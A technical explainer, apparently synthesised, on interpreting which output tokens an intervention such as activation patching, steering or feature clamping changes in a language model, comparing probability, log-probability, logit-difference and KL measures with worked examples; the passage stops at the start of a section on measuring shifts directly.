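# Interpreting which output tokens an intervention changes in language models

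## What does it mean for an intervention to change output tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks and sometimes single bytes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer neural networks, often make a deliberate change to one part of the network, called an intervention, and see how the probabilities change. An intervention usually makes some tokens more likely and others less likely, and researchers treat the tokens whose probabilities changed most as a description of the part they changed. If " her", " she" and " herself" all become more likely, they might conclude that the part is related to women.

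Whether that conclusion holds depends on how the model arrives at its probabilities and on what exactly the researcher compares.

### From a prompt to a probability

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a browser tool that lets people outside the field intervene on large models. Its example prompt is "The Colosseum is in the city of", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, completes with "Rome". The prompt is first split into tokens ("Colosseum" alone takes four). The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in the largest.

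Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, which *Competition of Mechanisms* writes compactly, in *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), as

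xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where xₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel: every layer reads from it and writes to it, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is how a fact about the Colosseum, worked out at the position of its last token, "um", can reach the final position, "of", where the model has to produce the name of a city.

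After the last layer, a normalisation step, LN, rescales the final vector h to a standard size. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as softmax(LN(h)W). A token's logit is high when the normalised vector points in a similar direction to that token's column, so pushing the vector towards the column for " Paris" raises the logit of " Paris" and of tokens with nearby columns.

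Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the same constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(zᵢ + c) equals exp(c) × exp(zᵢ), and the factor exp(c) cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, if the vocabulary held only Rome, Paris and London, logits of 4, 2 and 1 would give probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, and so would logits of 5, 3 and 2. Only the differences between logits affect the output, so a logit on its own has no absolute meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) raise this point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* as an argument against using a single answer's logit as a measure.

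### Ways to intervene

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, removes a component's contribution. While the model processes the Colosseum prompt, a researcher might replace the output of one attention head (one of several units that make up a layer's attention) with zeros, or with its average over a large body of text. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Either way, the result can be hard to interpret, because ablation removes everything the head carried, which might include the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that a place name should follow.

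Activation patching is more selective than deleting an activation (an internal value at some layer and position). The researcher replaces the activation with one from a run on a different prompt. Lincroft and colleagues ran "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and used the layer-20 vector at "Tower" to replace the layer-20 vector at "um" in the Colosseum prompt. The output changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the experiment doesn't test how the model handles English grammar or the request for a city. A different source prompt can test something else. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an Italian version of the sentence would help locate where the model holds the language, and "in the country of" would help locate where it holds which attribute of the landmark to retrieve.

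A steering vector is a direction that the researcher adds to the residual stream, at a chosen strength, to push the output towards a concept or behaviour. One simple way to make one is to average the activations on texts about Paris and subtract the average on texts about Rome. The researcher then adds the difference while the model runs on the Colosseum prompt. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) was an early demonstration that such vectors can redirect a model's output without changing its weights.

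Clamping works on directions that a second network has found. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of many possible directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained one with about 34 million such directions, or features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To clamp feature i they fixed its activity at a chosen value c, left the rest of the sum alone, and also kept the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Written out, with fᵢ for the feature's normal activity and dᵢ for its direction, the activation x becomes

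x′ = x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

so a clamp amounts to a steering vector whose strength adjusts to the input. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. On the Colosseum prompt, the equivalent would be to clamp a feature for Paris.

Finally, fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training, for example on a few hundred sentences that place the Colosseum in Paris. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and leaves the parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning may also alter weights throughout the network, so a researcher interpreting its effects has no single vector to identify as the change.

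### One difference per token

The comparison is the same in all five cases. In the baseline run, the researcher runs the prompt through the unmodified model and stores the token scores at one position, usually the last. The intervened run uses the same prompt with the change in place. The researcher then subtracts the baseline scores from the intervened scores, which gives one difference for each token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers for a single experiment on one prompt.

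With the three-city vocabulary, suppose an intervention adds 3 to the logit of Paris and leaves the other two logits unchanged.

| Token | Baseline logit | Intervened logit | Baseline probability | Intervened probability | Probability shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 4 | 4 | 84.4% | 26.5% | −57.8 |
| Paris | 2 | 5 | 11.4% | 72.1% | +60.7 |
| London | 1 | 1 | 4.2% | 1.3% | −2.9 |

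Rome's probability fell by more than 0.5 even though its logit did not change. Probabilities must sum to one, so when Paris gains probability, the other tokens together lose the same amount. The intervention therefore suppressed Rome as measured by probability but not by logit, and the choice of measure can change the order of the whole list of tokens.

A transformer computes a prediction at every position in the prompt, using only that position and earlier ones, so a patch at "um" cannot alter the predictions before it. Both runs must also process identical text, because each token a model produces becomes part of the input for the next step. If the baseline run continues with "Rome" and the intervened run with "Paris", a comparison one token later mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of different input.

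### Why researchers read the ends of the list

100,000 numbers are too many to read, so people sort them and look at the ten or twenty largest increases, and sometimes the largest decreases. There is some evidence, from one of the best-known collections of such lists, that this discards little of interest.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained SAEs on a very small, one-layer transformer. For each feature, they displayed texts on which it was active, the tokens whose logits it raised or lowered, and how ablating it changed the model's predictions. They computed the token lists without running the model, by multiplying the feature's direction through the remaining weights to the logits, with an approximation for the normalisation step. They then shifted the values in each list so that their median was zero, since adding a constant to every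 logit does not change the softmax output.

One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature had almost no effect on most vocabulary tokens but a large positive effect on a small, distinct group, which contained Arabic characters and the bytes that begin their encodings. Another feature, for DNA sequences, had "AGT" and "GCC" among its top tokens.

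Bricken and colleagues then looked for the same features in a second transformer, identical except for its random initialization. The two Arabic features were active on nearly the same text, with a correlation of 0.91, but their token effects across the whole vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. The Arabic tokens at the far end agreed between the models, while the mass of tokens in the middle looked much like random noise, which they attribute to interference between features that share too few dimensions. This supports reading the ends of the list, at least for a feature with such a clean cluster. It is weaker support for a fixed cut-off of ten or twenty tokens, since the method doesn't ensure that the cluster is that size.

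Researchers often use the tokens that a feature promotes or suppresses most to describe the feature. In July 2024, the research group EleutherAI reported on a pipeline in which one language model writes explanations for the features of another. The pipeline at first failed to explain one feature in Pythia, a family of small open models, because the texts that activated the feature had only function words and punctuation in common. The feature promoted the tokens " her", " she", " herself" and their variants, and the explaining model produced a sensible description once it was given them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) argued that anyone who plans to steer with a feature needs a description of its effect on the output. In the paper's tests, the descriptions that scored best combined evidence from the activating texts with evidence from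 the feature's effect on the output.

Researchers usually name a steering vector before they see which tokens it changes, so the list of tokens serves as a check. If a vector built from texts about Paris does not raise " Paris" or " France", something is probably wrong with the vector. The list can also expose side effects. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic feature, predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, as expected, but the prediction of a full stop improved. The feature had been suppressing punctuation that Arabic text shares with other scripts, an effect no one would think to look for from the label "Arabic script".

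### Three claims in one label

Someone who labels the tokens " her", " she" and " herself" as "female pronouns" makes three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the intervention changed these tokens, that the tokens share a meaning, and that this meaning describes what the intervention does.

A measured change in output tokens holds for a given prompt, position and intervention strength. A list of tokens derived from the weights alone is only a prediction of what will change. Bricken and colleagues named several ways their lists could overstate a feature's effect: the contribution might be too small to matter, the feature might be active only where other parts of the model had already made those tokens very unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation might be poor. They checked by ablating features and by holding them at high values while the model generated text,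 and concluded that none of these was a problem in practice. However, their model had one layer, so no later layer could change the result.

It can be hard to judge whether tokens share a meaning, because the same token can have several uses. "CAT" can be an animal or three nucleotides. "fr" can be an abbreviation for French or a fragment of base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues tested how well promoted tokens match explanations of features. They gave a language model an explanation based only on where a feature was active, and asked it which tokens the feature would promote. Half of the candidates were among the top tokens, so guessing would score 50%. The model averaged 74% for features and 58% for individual neurons. Lists of top tokens therefore tend to fit the explanations, but many individual tokens do not.

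The claim about what the intervention does is the strongest. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on bugs in several programming languages, but said this did not yet show anything about its effect. To test the effect, they clamped the feature to a high value on code without a bug, and the model wrote an error message as if there were one. Even a successful intervention supports only a narrow conclusion. The patch from the Eiffel Tower prompt changed "Rome" to "Paris", but Lincroft and colleagues note that this does not establish that the information is located only at that layer and position, or that the same site matters for any other pair of prompts.

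## By which measure should the changed tokens be ranked?

A sensible default is to sort the changed tokens by the shift in log-probability, drop tokens that stay very unlikely in both runs, and print the probability shift in the next column. Someone who mainly wants to know which token the model will write next should sort by probability instead. Both recommendations follow from how softmax works, and a five-token vocabulary is enough to show why.

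### Five tokens, six measures

Suppose a model gives " the" a probability of 0.50, " a" 0.30, " sad" 0.15, " happy" 0.049 and a rare word fragment 0.001. An intervention adds 1 to the logit of " happy" and 3 to the logit of the fragment, and leaves the other three logits unchanged. Each token's new probability is its old probability times the exponential of its logit shift, divided by the sum of these products over all five tokens, which is 0.95 + 0.049e + 0.001e³ = 1.103.

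| Token | Old probability | Logit shift | New probability | Probability shift | Log-probability shift | Change in log-odds | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" | 0.500 | 0 | 0.453 | −0.047 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.045 |
| " a" | 0.300 | 0 | 0.272 | −0.028 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.027 |
| " sad" | 0.150 | 0 | 0.136 | −0.014 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.013 |
| " happy" | 0.049 | +1 | 0.121 | +0.072 | +0.90 | +0.98 | +0.109 |
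| fragment | 0.001 | +3 | 0.018 | +0.017 | +2.90 | +2.92 | +0.053 |

The probability shift is the new probability minus the old one. In a thousand samples of the next token, about 72 more would be " happy" than before the intervention and about 17 more would be the fragment, so " happy" ranks first. The token " the" loses the most probability, although the intervention did not change its logit.

The log-probability shift is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. " happy" became about 2.5 times as likely and the fragment about 18 times as likely, so the fragment ranks first. The log-probabilities of the three tokens whose logits did not change all fell by the same small amount.

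A raw logit shift is the change an intervention makes to a token's score before softmax. Its zero point is arbitrary, so many researchers centre the shifts by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary. The mean here is 0.8, so the centred shifts are −0.8 for the first three tokens, +0.2 for " happy" and +2.2 for the fragment. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that TransformerLens, a widely used library for this kind of work, keeps logits at mean zero by default.

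For one prompt and one position, raw logit shifts, centred logit shifts and log-probability shifts always rank tokens in the same order. Centring subtracts the mean shift from every token's logit shift, and softmax also subtracts a single number from all of them (0.098 in this example), so neither can change the order. The three measures differ only in where zero falls, which matters when tokens are sorted by absolute size. For example, " the" has an absolute centred shift of 0.8 and would outrank " happy" at 0.2. The problem is extreme with five tokens but usually slight with 100,000, where a few large shifts barely move the mean.

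The odds of a token are its probability divided by the probability of all other tokens, p / (1 − p), and the change in log-odds is the logarithm of this ratio after the intervention minus its logarithm before. This is almost identical to the change in log-probability for rare tokens, but the two differ when a token is already likely. A token that goes from 0.90 to 0.99 gains only 0.10 in log-probability, because a probability can't exceed one, but it gains 2.40 in log-odds.

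Finally, one can compare each token's rank in the model's output before and after the intervention. In the example, the five tokens keep their order, so this measure shows no change. The token " happy" would need a logit shift of 1.12 to pass " sad" and 2.32 to pass an unchanged " the", and its rank stays the same until it passes another token. In a real vocabulary, rank can also exaggerate a change. Tens of thousands of tokens have nearly equal, very low logits, so a token can climb thousands of places and still be an implausible next word.

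### Why probability shifts favour likely tokens

The disagreement between probability and logits has a short derivation. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The last term rises by pⱼ for each unit added to logit j, if the addition is small. A set of small logit shifts Δz therefore changes ln pᵢ by Δzᵢ minus the sum of pⱼΔzⱼ over all tokens. A small change in pᵢ equals pᵢ times the change in its logarithm, so

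Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × (Δzᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ Δzⱼ)

A token's probability shift is its old probability times the difference between its logit shift and the average logit shift, where the average weights each token by its old probability. In the example, that average is 0.049 × 1 + 0.001 × 3 = 0.052. The rule then predicts a shift of 0.5 × (0 − 0.052) = −0.026 for " the" and 0.001 × (3 − 0.052) ≈ +0.003 for the fragment. The fragment's logit shift is much further from the average, but its probability shift is smaller because its old probability is only 0.001.

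The rule gets the order right here and the sizes wrong. The true shifts were −0.047 and +0.017, since logit shifts of 1 and 3 aren't small. With shifts a tenth as large, the rule comes within 15% of the true value for all five tokens. The exact version, which works at any size, is

Δpᵢ = pᵢ × (exp(Δzᵢ − L) − 1), with L = ln Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δzⱼ)

and L is the 0.098 from before.

If an intervention changes only one logit, the average becomes pᵢΔzᵢ and the rule simplifies to pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)Δzᵢ. The same small logit change therefore has the most effect on a token at 50% and almost none on a token near 0% or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a logit increase of 2, which can raise a token's probability by 1 or 40 percentage points, depending on its starting probability. Softmax gives roughly those gains for starting probabilities of 0.16% and 13.5%, and a gain of about 4 points from 95%.

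Logit shifts have the reverse problem, because the baseline probability doesn't enter into them. Most of a vocabulary is extremely unlikely at any given position, and any of those tokens can top a logit list if its score happens to move. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* contains a published case. The researchers made a steering vector for weddings and added it to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They ran 500 web documents through the steered and unsteered versions, recorded the log-probability that each version gave to the token that actually came next, and averaged the difference for every token with more than 20 occurrences. These are seven of the largest increases:

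| Token | Mean log-probability shift | Typical baseline probability | Approximate gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| bride | +1.62 | 0.13% | +0.5 |
| wedding | +1.03 | 1.0% | +1.8 |
| weddings | +1.01 | 0.12% | +0.2 |
| OG | +0.87 | 0.0013% | +0.002 |
| married | +0.86 | 0.99% | +1.4 |
| 08 | +0.71 | 0.0021% | +0.002 |
| marry | +0.59 | 3.0% | +2.4 |

The paper gives the shifts and the baseline log-probabilities. The last two columns convert these to probabilities. The conversion is rough, because the exponential of an average logarithm is not an average probability, but it is good enough to show how the ranking changes. "marry" moves from last of the seven by log-probability shift to first by probability gain. "OG" ranks just above "married" by log-probability shift, yet "married" gained nearly 800 times as much probability. The two tokens with no obvious link to weddings are also by far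 the least likely, and a later section discusses why such tokens move.

Ranking by change in probability also produces false entries. Suppose that the intervention had left " happy" and the fragment alone and lowered the logit of " the" by 3. The probability of " a" would then rise from 0.30 to 0.57, the largest gain in the list, and " sad" would come second. A reader might conclude that the intervention promotes " a" when it only lowered the logit of " the". Log-probability shifts don't fully solve this, since all four remaining tokens would show the same gain of 0.64, but a reader who sees four identical gains can at least suspect a common cause. The raw logit shifts would show one fall of 3 and four zeros.

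### Contributions to the KL divergence

KL divergence puts the distance between two probability distributions into one number. With pᵢ for the baseline probabilities and qᵢ for the intervened ones, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Each term of the sum belongs to one token, so tokens can be ranked by their terms. A token's term is its log-probability shift times its new probability, so this measure is a compromise between the two already described. In the example, " happy" contributes 0.109 and the fragment 0.053. The fragment contributes less, despite its far larger ratio, because its new probability is only 0.018. Tokens whose probability fell contribute negative amounts, but the total, 0.077 here, is never negative.

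The order of the two distributions matters. KL(p‖q) weights each token by its old probability. In this direction " the" has the largest term, +0.049, while " happy" has −0.044 and the fragment a negligible −0.003. The total drops to 0.046. KL(q‖p) highlights tokens the model has started to favour, and KL(p‖q) highlights tokens it has moved away from. A list of "KL contributions" is therefore ambiguous unless it states the direction.

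*LocUS* (2026) applies the same formula to texts. To find the vocabulary that marks a property, the paper compares how often each word occurs in texts with and without the property, and scores each word by its term in the KL sum, in both directions. It then removes stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") and merges the 70 highest-scoring words from each direction into one list. In roughly a third of cases, the researchers also removed overly generic words by hand. The need for this clean-up is to be expected, because weighting by probability keeps rare fragments low in the ranking but lets in common words whose frequency differs a little between the two sets of texts.

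The total is instead useful for measuring how far an intervention has moved the output as a whole. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) analyses how large the KL divergence between steered and unsteered outputs can become, and uses it to limit the strength of a steering vector. The total doesn't show whether the right tokens moved. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, a random vector changed GPT-2 XL's output distribution more, as measured by KL, than an anger vector of the same length. The paper attributes this to the anger vector's more targeted effects.

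### Keeping rare tokens out without losing real ones

The simplest way to keep rare tokens off the top of a logit list is to set a minimum probability, for example by dropping every token below 1% and sorting the rest by log-probability shift. A 1% minimum on the baseline probability removes the fragment from the five-token example, while a 1% minimum on the larger of the baseline and post-intervention probabilities keeps it, because it rose to 1.8%. The second version is usually better, because filtering on the baseline alone deletes tokens that the intervention raised from near zero, and those may be the most interesting ones. No threshold is obviously correct, so it's worth checking whether the top of the list stays the same when the threshold is ten times higher or lower.

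Another remedy is to rank only tokens that were plausible under the unmodified model. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this restriction in a method that changes the logits directly to control properties such as reading level and politeness. At each step, the method takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, picks the half most typical of the target style, and adds 1.5 to their logits. Tokens outside the 100 get no boost, however typical they are. A ranking of changed tokens can use the same cut-off, but it would hide more than a minimum probability applied to both runs, because it excludes any token outside the unmodified model's top 100, however likely the intervention makes it.

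An and colleagues also had to keep rare tokens from dominating their scores of how typical each token is of a target style. They compute a log-odds score from token counts in texts with and without that style, then divide it by an estimate of its standard error. With their settings and two large text collections of equal size, a token that occurs twice in the target texts and never in the others gets a raw score of about 4.6. A token that occurs 200 times in the target texts and 100 times in the others gets only 0.68. After the division, the rare token scores 0.65 and the common one 5.6, because two occurrences are very weak evidence. The same correction would work on shifts measured over many prompts. A later section discusses whether a given shift exceeds the noise.

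An and colleagues also make a distinction that applies well beyond their method. Among the tokens their bias affected, they separated "decisive promotions", which took first place only after the bias, from "concordant" tokens, which received the bias but were in first place anyway. In a text about the Amazon written for an advanced reading level, the decisive promotions included "exploitation", "prosperity" and "revenue". In the elementary version they included "forest", "other" and "also". They chose these texts for readability and present them as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often each kind occurs.

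Applied to a list of changed tokens, this split shows whether a shift would change the output of a model that always picks the most likely token. In the five-token example, " happy" gained the most probability, but " the" stayed in first place, so no token was decisively promoted. In the three-city example of the previous section, " Paris" was decisively promoted. Like any measure based on rank, the split can miss large shifts, since a token that rises to 49% behind a rival at 50% doesn't count as decisively promoted. It is best used as an extra column in the list.

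If there's room for only two columns, log-probability shift and probability shift are a good pair. A token that ranks high on both has changed a lot and matters to the output. One that ranks high only by log-probability is probably rare. A token with a large probability gain but a modest log-probability gain was already likely, and may have gained only because other tokens lost probability. Publishing one shift with the baseline value works nearly as well, because the reader can work out the other ranking from them, as the wedding example shows.

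### The debate in activation patching

Researchers who use activation patching have argued about which measure to use for longer than those who read token lists have. Their problem is usually narrower, because they know which answer they are interested in and want to find the parts of the model that produce it.

A standard test is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should continue with " Mary". The researcher makes a corrupted prompt, for instance by changing the second "John" to "Mary" so that the right answer becomes " John". They then run the corrupted prompt while restoring one component's activation from the clean run, and see how much of the original behaviour comes back. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared three ways of measuring this:

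- the probability of " Mary" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run
- the logit of " Mary" minus the logit of " John", rescaled so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery
- the KL divergence of the corrupted run from the clean run, minus that of the patched run from the clean run

Zhang and Nanda found that probability can miss components that work against the right answer. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had identified two attention heads that push " Mary" down. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's effect. Logit difference and KL detected both heads, but probability detected only one. The corrupted prompt had already reduced the probability of " Mary" to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Detection required a fall of 0.027, and the missed head produced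 a fall of 0.022, most of what was possible. When they replaced all the names in the prompt with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Probability then missed both heads, while logit difference could still detect them.

The first-order rule predicts this result, because when pᵢ is near zero, the probability shift is also near zero, however much the logit changes. The same applies to suppressed tokens, since only tokens with a substantial baseline probability can have a large drop in probability. For example, a steering vector might strongly suppress a slur, but the slur would not appear among the largest probability losses on any prompt where the model was already unlikely to write it.

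The choice of measure also affected a well-known claim about where models look up facts. An influential 2022 paper had argued that the MLP layers do this at the last token of the subject, such as the final piece of "Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and found that the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead of swapping in a different landmark, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the last token had the larger effect by probability but the smaller one by logit difference. They recommend logit difference and advise against probability in general.

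Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the logits are a linear function of it, apart from the final normalisation. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore always changes the difference by 1, while its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the model. Components that raise the logits of all names equally change probability and log-probability but not the logit difference. A serious weakness they list is that a patch can improve the logit difference without restoring anything useful. The wrong answer usually has a high logit in the corrupted run, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its output lowers that logit. They advise looking at the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately, computing several measures, and treating agreement among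 them as stronger evidence than any single measure.

KL doesn't require anyone to choose an answer in advance, and it penalises a change in either direction. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that it also counts plenty of variation that the researcher may not care about. It can also cause numerical problems, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, because a computer can round a very small probability down to exactly zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

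Those comparisons used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, but the preference for logit difference has lasted. *Beyond Patching* (2026) still treats it as the standard measure in IOI-style work, and scores only the first token of multi-token answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, says the logit difference is often more informative than a single token's probability. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists both logit difference and KL as accepted ways to check explanations of model behaviour.

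Probability is still used when the answer is a group of tokens. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) adds up the probabilities of all continuations that fit an idiom's figurative reading, does the same for the literal reading, and measures how an intervention changes each total. Wu and colleagues study agreement with subjects such as "The book on the table" by subtracting the total probability of all plural verbs from that of all singular verbs. Probability works well here because the sum is the chance that the next token belongs to the group. A sum of logits has no such meaning, and it counts an obscure verb as much as " is". If the two groups differ in size, adding a constant to every logit also changes the difference between their sums, even though the model's output stays the same.

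The case for logits needs an adjustment before it applies to lists of changed tokens. In the IOI test, the researcher chose " Mary" and " John" beforehand, and both are plausible continuations. An open-ended list is instead drawn from the largest shifts among 100,000 tokens, most of which the model would never write at that position. Log-probability shift is a good default because the argument that logits reflect what a component does still holds. But the ranking also needs a probability filter to exclude implausible tokens, which the patching experiments avoided by comparing two sensible names.

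### Averaging over prompts and positions

A list from a single prompt mostly reflects that prompt, so researchers usually average over many. Whether they average probabilities or log-probabilities can then determine whether a token counts as promoted or suppressed. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 on one prompt and 0.0005 on another, and an intervention halves the first and multiplies the second by ten. The token's mean probability drops from 0.250 to 0.128, but its mean log-probability rises by 0.80.

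A single prompt can also determine the ranking. Suppose that " happy" rises from 1% to 5% on each of ten prompts, while " Paris" rises from 20% to 80% on one prompt and doesn't move on the other nine. " Paris" ranks higher by mean change in probability (6 points to 4), but " happy" ranks higher by mean change in log-probability (1.61 to 0.14). One prompt can distort the log-probability ranking too. A token that rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand on a single prompt, and doesn't move on the rest, averages 1.38, almost level with " happy". The median over prompts resists both kinds of outlier, as does a count of the prompts on which the token rose. Averages can also hide reversals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes steering vectors that work on average but have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*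 likewise warns that good average scores can mask failures on particular inputs.

Rescaling each prompt's result before averaging can make the average less reliable. Wu and colleagues studied a common score that divides the effect found in a part of the model by the effect found in the whole model, where 1 is ideal. The score was sometimes extremely bad on particular inputs, and they trace most of these cases to the division. If the part's effect falls short by 0.3, the score is off by 0.075 when the whole model's effect is 4, but by 3 when the whole model's effect is 0.1. A handful of prompts on which the model hardly responds can therefore dominate the average. It's safer to average the numerator and denominator separately, then divide once.

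Logit and log-probability shifts still rank tokens in the same order after averaging, provided that every token's average covers the same prompts and positions. This is because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every token at a given position, even though that number varies between prompts and positions. The wedding experiment didn't use the same positions for every token. It measured each token only where that token came next in the text, so the average for "bride" comes from passages that mention brides and the average for "Apple" largely from passages about a company. Such an average shows how much the vector helps the model predict "bride" where it is the next word. Measuring how far the vector raises "bride" in general requires recording the whole vocabulary at every position.

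### Which way the sign points

When a steering vector is added at positive strength, subtracting the baseline run from the intervened run gives positive shifts for the tokens the vector promotes. When a component is ablated, the tokens it promotes have negative shifts, because the component is active only in the baseline run.

The five-token example shows this when run in reverse. Suppose that a feature causes the two logit shifts and is active in the baseline, so " happy" starts at 0.121 and the fragment at 0.018. Ablating the feature returns them to 0.049 and 0.001. The largest increase is now +0.047, for " the", whose logit the feature doesn't directly affect. Anyone who interprets the feature by the top token will describe it as a feature for the word "the". Multiplying every probability change by −1 puts " happy" back on top. The reversal may be less exact in a real network. Heimersheim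 and Nanda describe later components that compensate when an earlier one is ablated and, in one study, restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation can make a component look weaker than it is.

The direction of patching also matters. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one raises the tokens that the clean activation supports, while copying the corrupted activation into the clean run lowers them. Steering at negative strength and clamping a feature below its normal activity also reverse the list. With KL in the form that Zhang and Nanda use, a positive score means that the patch brought the output closer to the clean run, but it doesn't indicate whether any particular token went up or down. A caption such as "top tokens for this feature" doesn't specify any of this, and writing out the subtraction above the list takes less space than an explanation.

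## Can the list be read from the weights, or must the intervention be run?

A list computed from the weights is a prediction, and its accuracy depends mostly on where in the network the intervention happens. Near the last layer, the list is usually a decent guess. In the early layers, it often consists of word fragments, even when the intervention has a clear effect. Claiming that an intervention changed certain tokens therefore requires running the model with the intervention, but when there are millions of features to search, it makes sense to start with the weights.

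| Route | Calculation | Cost for each direction | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (logit lens, VocabProj) | Multiply the direction by the unembedding matrix | One matrix multiplication | Everything that later layers do with the direction |
| Measurement (TokenChange) | Run the model with and without the intervention and average the logit shifts | A run over about 1,000 tokens | Effects that appear only on other prompts |
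| Jacobian lens | Multiply the direction by an average derivative, then by the unembedding matrix | Two matrix multiplications, after a one-off calculation for each layer | Differences between prompts, and the effects of large changes |

### Multiplying a direction by the unembedding matrix

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, takes a residual-stream vector from a middle layer and treats it as if it came from the last one. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, then ranks the tokens by score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, do the same to a feature's direction and call the method VocabProj. For a direction v, the token scores are

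w = LN(v)W

They take the 50 highest-scoring tokens as the ones the feature promotes and the 50 lowest as the ones it suppresses, and a language model turns the two lists into a description.

The ranking doesn't depend on how active the feature is, because the activity multiplies every token's score by the same number (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026, *Query Lens*). But the size of the scores means little, because the normalisation stretches v to the standard length of a whole residual-stream vector. If the feature contributes a vector only 2% as long as the final residual-stream vector, a projected score of 20 corresponds to a logit shift of about 0.4.

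The method assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this as treating the unembedding matrix as a universal decoder. People apply the method to residual-stream vectors, attention heads, neurons and SAE features.

The result depends on whether one projects an activation or a change in an activation. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) notes that signals common to many inputs, often function words, dominate the projection of a single activation. Subtracting the activation of a closely matched prompt removes them. For an intervention, this means projecting the vector it added, which in the Colosseum example is the Eiffel Tower activation minus the activation it replaced.

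This calculation should use an SAE feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the residual stream, and not its encoder direction, which determines when the feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens a feature promotes, and compare the encoder direction with the model's input embeddings to find the tokens that activate it. A list made from the encoder direction may look just as sensible, but it describes the feature's input.

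Projection takes little enough computation to apply to every feature in a model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that it takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations for all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Collecting texts that activate the same features takes about 140 times as many, even with a small sample of text. Projection also works on "dead" features, which never become active on the dataset that researchers use to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts for 1,850 dead features from the tokens and descriptions that their output-based methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers.

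### Running the model with the feature clamped

TokenChange, the second method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, measures the shift directly:

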